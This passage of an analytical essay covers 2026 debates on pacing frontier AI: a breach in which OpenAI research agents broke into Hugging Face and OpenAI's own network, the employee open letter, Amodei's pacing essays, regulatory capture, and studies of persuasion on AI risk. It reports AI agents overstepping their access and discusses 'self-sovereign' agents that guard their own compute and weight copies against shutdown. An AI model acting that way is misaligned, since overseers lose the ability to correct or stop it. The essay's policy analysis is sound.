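He also had a less admirable reason to talk about the industry's pace. A company whose staff have ignored an alarm benefits if public discussion turns to a race in which everyone is trapped. He committed himself to little, too, since "may have to" leaves open when the need would arise. OpenAI's own safety policy was supposed to settle that. It defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the breach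 might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The statement OpenAI had helped to draft appeared on 28 July, and within about a day 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI systems did the research. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier of automated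 AI development.

The statement did not ask any company to slow down, and it did not specify a speed or a trigger or propose a law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted the means to arrange a pause later, not a pause now. This made the statement easy to sign for people who disagreed about how near the danger was. It also means that a signature is not evidence that the signer supported a slowdown in 2026.

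Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. But Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in the *Wall Street Journal* that he was surprised the discussion was "so filled with doom", Semafor reported. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

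Those totals are hard to interpret without the number of people who could have signed. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The 96% of employees across the three companies who had not signed were not necessarily opposed, since many do no research and the count came on the day of publication. The differences between companies suggest that views depend on where people work, either because Anthropic attracts worried people or because signing was easier there. Most signatories at Anthropic and OpenAI had their employers' approval, so they risked little.

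Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was too soft. The signatories had written that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could control machines that were improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

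### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In September, Amodei went further than the July statement and called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that, since about the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face breach. After studying it, he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved no better could take over machines across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's models had caused similar but milder incidents.

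His plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access and check that it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law was an obstacle. Those governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately and made the other two conditional on what others did.

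Amodei again denied that he should have held this view earlier. He wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for safety researchers and wrote that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

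That is a fair argument about laboratory research, but Amodei also argued for slowing down because society needs time to deliberate. Legislators could have used extra time in 2023 too, and he had complained in June that they were far behind. The signatories of the 2023 letter, including Yoshua Bengio, were therefore less mistaken than he implied.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development. He also opposed broad preemption of state laws, arguing that any federal law should mainly be a floor, and he wanted companies that complied with it to remain liable for harm they caused through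 carelessness. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed to state laws and lawsuits than a company seeking protection from them would want.

Opponents of binding rules and a slower pace usually cite China. In September, Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei's answer was a coalition of democracies, which he had proposed in June. Its members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, agree on safety rules and defend one another against attacks that use AI. Other countries could join once they met its standards. He argued that democracies could slow down without being overtaken if export controls kept China far enough behind.

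The coalition is the part of Amodei's programme most likely to provoke China, whose cooperation he wants. He compares a state without powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, which gives Chinese officials good reason to resist being left behind. The coalition also serves Anthropic's interests, since Chinese open models compete with its paid ones. In the summer Amodei asked for action against industrial-scale distillation, though he said Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models, according to Willison.

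The November essay is also in tension with the company's reasoning in February. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company attracts recruits and customers by adopting a good practice, which pushes its rivals to copy it. If rivals would copy a pause, Anthropic had less reason to drop its promise to pause alone. But a race to the top will not slow frontier AI development if rivals copy only practices that demand little of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic must race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which makes the others race as well.

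### The case for suspecting regulatory capture

Critics can accept that the danger is real and still think these plans would benefit the leading companies. Those companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and testers that certification would require, as Axios notes, and start-ups and open-source developers do not. In a hypothetical example, compliance costs of $30 million a year would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion and 60% for one that takes in $50 million. If the industry also funds the body that writes the tests, as in Hassabis's plan, the tests may come to resemble what the largest companies already do.

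A limit on pace could benefit the leading companies even more. If every company must slow down, today's leaders are likely to stay ahead, and they can spend less on competing with each other. In most industries, regulators would treat an agreement between rivals to delay better products as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult without government support.

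Anthropic was also raising money at the time. It had reportedly filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before it called on 4 June for a global mechanism to slow AI development, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay on pacing. Warnings that AI is about to transform the world make an AI company sound valuable, and shareholders would welcome a rule that kept new competitors out.

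The tests would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which is meant to spare small firms. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to have it tested. But the threshold would have to rise as computing gets cheaper, or it would cover more small developers each year.

The listing is also a poor explanation for Amodei's position as a whole. He had set out his reasons for waiting in 2024 and his sequence of rules in January 2026. Investors have mixed feelings about giving the government power to block releases, because it would use that power first on frontier companies. Anthropic kept asking for such a power even after the June directive against its own models. People with no AI products to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, wanted restrictions at least as strict.

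The suspicion of regulatory capture is therefore a weaker objection to compulsory testing than to an industry-funded tester or a limit on pace. Amodei's proposal does not specify whether government staff or private firms would do the testing. If public testers charged companies in proportion to revenue, testing would give large companies much less of an advantage, so their reaction to such a proposal would reveal a good deal about their motives.

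### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's pauses came after an accident. It deactivated the research model behind most of the breach and tightened its systems "at the cost of research velocity". It also slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman said that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". In late August the company was still holding back its next model, Astra.

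These steps involved real sacrifice, but a company acting only out of self-interest might have taken most of them. OpenAI could hardly continue the same tests while its models were breaking into its own network and state attorneys general were asking it to preserve documents. It had never meant to sell the deactivated model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after its report on the breach.

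Anthropic's delay is better evidence of belief because no accident forced it. The company put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said there had been no security incident and no credible concern about one. He added that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would equal almost half of a three-month gap.

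There are reasons to discount the delay somewhat. Stronger protection for the weights also protects the shareholders' main asset, and staff could keep improving existing models during it. The announcement came from the company itself, though the embedded evaluators, who had started work by then, could make later claims of this kind easier to check. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The wait is a small sacrifice, which Amodei presented as a first step towards a speed limit.

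OpenAI did poorly on a harder test, its conduct towards binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. An audit law binds competitors too, so fear of falling behind does not explain the opposition, though OpenAI may have preferred a single national rule. Congress had not yet voted on Amodei's proposals, so Anthropic had not had to choose between the law it asked for and a weaker one.

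State legislators did not want to wait for the federal government. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly website, 2026). Two days later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

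OpenAI's research continued. On the day of Pachocki's post, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", one of its goals on the way to self-improving AI. Two days later, it said that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

That same day Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best.

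## Analysts who explain their own changes, and experiments on persuasion

The AI policy analysts Jack Clark, Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball have each published an account of changing position. Clark and Frazier came to want less regulation, while Ball came to want more. Such accounts include reasons that a vote or a press release leaves out, but the writer chooses which reasons to give. Researchers have also recorded people's views on AI's dangers before and after they spent weeks arguing about the subject or read something meant to persuade them, and most participants' views changed little.

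### Clark on early warnings

Clark worked on policy at OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, and later co-founded Anthropic. He looked back on the GPT-2 decision in a June 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a lesson Clark took from financial trading, that someone who is right about what will happen still has little chance of being right about when. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

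Clark also called policy a ratchet, because governments seldom give back power once they have it. He had therefore grown wary of licences for AI developers and of new agencies to enforce them. He preferred a few measures that would be useful however AI developed, rather than strict controls based on one confident forecast.

So Clark still expected AI to become dangerous, but he had lost confidence in his timing and become more worried about state power. In the discussion under *GPT2, Five Years On*, a commenter who appears to be Clark replied that it would help in every possible future if more people, including some in government, kept track of what AI systems can do.

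The ratchet argument is weaker than it looked in 2024. President Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirements on his first day in office, so some powers are easy to take away, though an agency created by law would be harder to abolish. Uncertainty about dates can support acting early as well as waiting, since a danger can arrive sooner or later than expected. Clark's conclusion also suited his employer, Anthropic, which asked California a month after the essay to drop the new agency proposed in SB 1047. Two years later, the company wanted the federal government to be able to block releases, the kind of power Clark had warned about.

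### Frazier on the cost of caution

Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, published *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper* while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He says that a few years earlier he would have put preventing unlikely catastrophes first. By the time he wrote it, he mainly feared that people would miss out on AI's benefits, and he wanted to stop states from passing strict safety laws that he might once have endorsed.

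He gives three reasons. At a summit organised by Meta, he had heard about surgeons who used AI to restore a paralysed woman's voice and materials scientists who could make some predictions 10,000 times faster. He had read research by Jeffrey Ding and others, who argue that the country that spreads a technology through its economy gains more than the one that invents it. And he had come to think that his fellow lawyers had obstructed housing and public transport, and would obstruct AI too through vague standards and yearly audits.

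Frazier changed his estimate of the harm caution does and his trust in the people who would administer it. His reasons don't concern how likely a catastrophe is, and he still accepts that one could happen. He argues that safety rules do certain harm now to prevent speculative harm later, but preventing even an unlikely disaster can justify certain harm. Suppose a rule delays medicines and so causes 1,000 deaths a year, but also reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. If it reduces that chance by more than 1 in 100,000, it saves more lives than it loses on average. Frazier gives no figures for the harm that rules would cause or prevent, and he doesn't explain how an audit of the largest models would have delayed the surgeons. His examples of success also came partly from a company with an interest in presenting them.

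### Ball's statements and his jobs

| Date | Ball's job | What he said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank | Criticised SB 1047 |
| April–August 2025 | White House adviser on AI | Helped write the AI Action Plan |
| After August 2025 | Outside government | Expected superintelligence but thought governments should react to events |
| Spring 2026 | Outside government | Called for mandatory audits of AI developers |
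| September 2026 | Head of strategic futures at OpenAI | Warned of a loss of control |

Ball's call for audits is the clearest change. He made it in the *New York Times* with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. The Week reported that they wanted independent expert bodies, overseen by the government, to check developers' safety claims. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, although it contained much else that Ball could object to. OpenAI's interests explain the proposal poorly, since the company was resisting such audits at the state level.

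Ball's warning appeared in *On the Loose*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so someone could ultimately have shut them down. Ball expects later agents to be "self-sovereign", meaning they pay for their own computing power and keep copies of their weights in many places. They need not be conscious to do this. An agent with a long task may protect its money and its copies because it needs them to finish. Ball considers such agents inevitable because nobody can make every AI company in the world build well-behaved systems.

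Ball still opposes bans. He thinks a ban on self-sovereign agents would drive the harmless ones into crime, as drug prohibition did with the drug trade. He would give each agent a permanent identifier so that others could trace it to a responsible person. If an agent had no responsible person and broke the law, others could use the identifier to shut it out of the economy. He also still doubts the state's competence, and predicts that a federally led identification scheme would probably fail. His view of how governments should work has therefore changed much less than his willingness to talk about the danger.

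Ball apologises for having written in tamer terms than he believed, particularly in 2024 and 2025, when people who mentioned serious risks were called "doomers" and lost influence. An earlier interview partly supports his account, though people often describe their past selves as wiser than they were. After leaving the White House, he told Robert Wiblin that superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years and that the use of AI in bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously". He also said that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", and by September 2026 there had been a serious incident for it to react to.

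The apology is also a reason for caution. Ball adjusted his tone to his audience in 2024 and could be doing so again in 2026, when the chief scientist of his employer, OpenAI, was warning of the dangers. The claim that nobody could have prevented self-sovereign agents is also convenient for OpenAI, which builds agents. But Ball embarrassed the company by telling Axios that it had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, which he called "the big issue".

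### Karnofsky on who counts as an expert

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, changed his mind a decade earlier. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes his explanation. After reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, he concluded that no academic field had expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that he had "misjudged" the subject and hoped to recognise the next one faster.

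The premise about whom to believe changed. If there are no mainstream experts on a danger, someone who waits for them to raise the alarm will wait forever. But the new premise leaves few outsiders who could correct the people already worried. Open Philanthropy's first inquiry was a series of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of catastrophe. It later paid for a more demanding test, in which worried people had to face sceptics.

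### The persuasion tournament

That test grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran with 169 people from June to October 2022. Eighty were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The remaining 89 were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity.

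Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts, and how the organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. To reward persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. Some bonuses also depended on how well people predicted one another's forecasts.

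The table gives the median estimates for AI in this tournament and in the institute's 2023 follow-up study. The tournament estimates cover human extinction by 2100. The follow-up estimates also include a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

| Study | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | 6% | 3% |
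| Follow-up, 2023 | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Follow-up, 2023 | Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates roughly halved during the tournament, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. But the superforecasters' estimate also fell, moving away from the experts', and the experts' final estimate was still about eight times as high. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, put little weight on the convergence in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts. The usual statistical tests also assume that people change their forecasts independently, but these forecasters had been debating each other. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg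 and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

The format may be partly to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous usernames. Replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were the ones who left, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

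The largest shift in the project came from people who heard no arguments. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The team then showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In a later version without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on offer. For someone without a settled view, "2%" may mean little more than "unlikely", so small changes in such estimates are poor evidence that anyone has learned something.

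The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did equally well overall, so the results do not settle which group deserves more trust. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The institute has since set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks specialists for forecasts at regular intervals. The panel does not test any argument, but it records views as people hold them, so researchers will not have to rely on what people later remember thinking.

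### Eight weeks of argument

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament turned out as it did because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had dozens of other questions to answer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were not. The worried group were all experts, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

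The two groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain their remaining disagreement.

Almost all of the disagreement remained. The worried group's median fell by five percentage points, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points. If a sceptic at 0.10% gives extra weight *w* to an opponent's 25%, the new estimate is 0.10 + 24.9*w*, so *w* must be about 0.0008 to reach 0.12%. Eight weeks of discussion with informed opponents therefore raised the weight that the median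 sceptic gave to the opponents' estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. Let *U* be a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and *C* a possible crux. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the two estimates they would hold after learning whether *C* had happened, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

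P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + [1 − P(*C*)] × P(*U* given not *C*).

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it a probability of only about 1%, and without it their estimate would fall to roughly 0.09%. On average, they expected the answer to move their estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

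This explains how people can be open to evidence and still expect to keep disagreeing. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The Hugging Face breach was a partial demonstration, but, as Ball points out, the agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. Someone should ask the eleven sceptics what they think of it.

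Much of the remaining dispute was about speed. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

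The sceptics based their answers on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants based theirs on the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. No event before 2030 is likely to show which comparison fits AI better. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds, which suggests that a respected colleague's change of mind may persuade people when an opponent's argument does not.

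### Readings, headlines and a public talk

A randomised experiment isolates the effect of an argument better than an analyst's own account does, because participants are assigned at random to read it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI misuse that did not discuss extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

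Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Some readers disputed the texts, including one who complained of authors who "extrapolate naively" from a graph.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the tendency Hinton described when he discussed subgoals, were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, which could explain the correlation instead. The sceptical superforecasters also count against Field's explanation, because they understood the arguments after 80 hours and kept their view.

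The public seems easier to persuade. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This answers, at least for individual readers, the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. The experiments did not test whether such warnings distract funders and regulators.

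A study at Harvard University reported the most striking change but has the weakest design. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk by Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, but the mean rose by only about 6 points. Most respondents (54 of 89) did not change their answer.

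| Knowledge of the subject before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have the most to learn from an hour's discussion, but the last row rests on two people. There was also no comparison group, the speaker helped measure his own effect on the audience, and people who have just heard a lecture may give the answer they think is expected. Nobody asked them again a month later. The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed, before Soares spoke, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

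### From forecasts to policy

All these studies measured beliefs about danger, but none measured whether people changed their minds about which laws they wanted. People can disagree about the danger and still support the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of a disaster and a 25% chance called for the same policy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still agree on measures such as making AI companies liable for harm, a guess that would be easy to test.

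The participants were also volunteers with no voters, party or employer to answer to. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) gives more direct evidence about people with power, although it reports a survey, not an experiment. It compares answers from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, and by 2023 a majority of the Republican officials were in favour. Republicans and Democrats still differed more about what the government should do than about what AI would do to society, so an official can agree with a rival about the dangers and still vote against the rival's policies.
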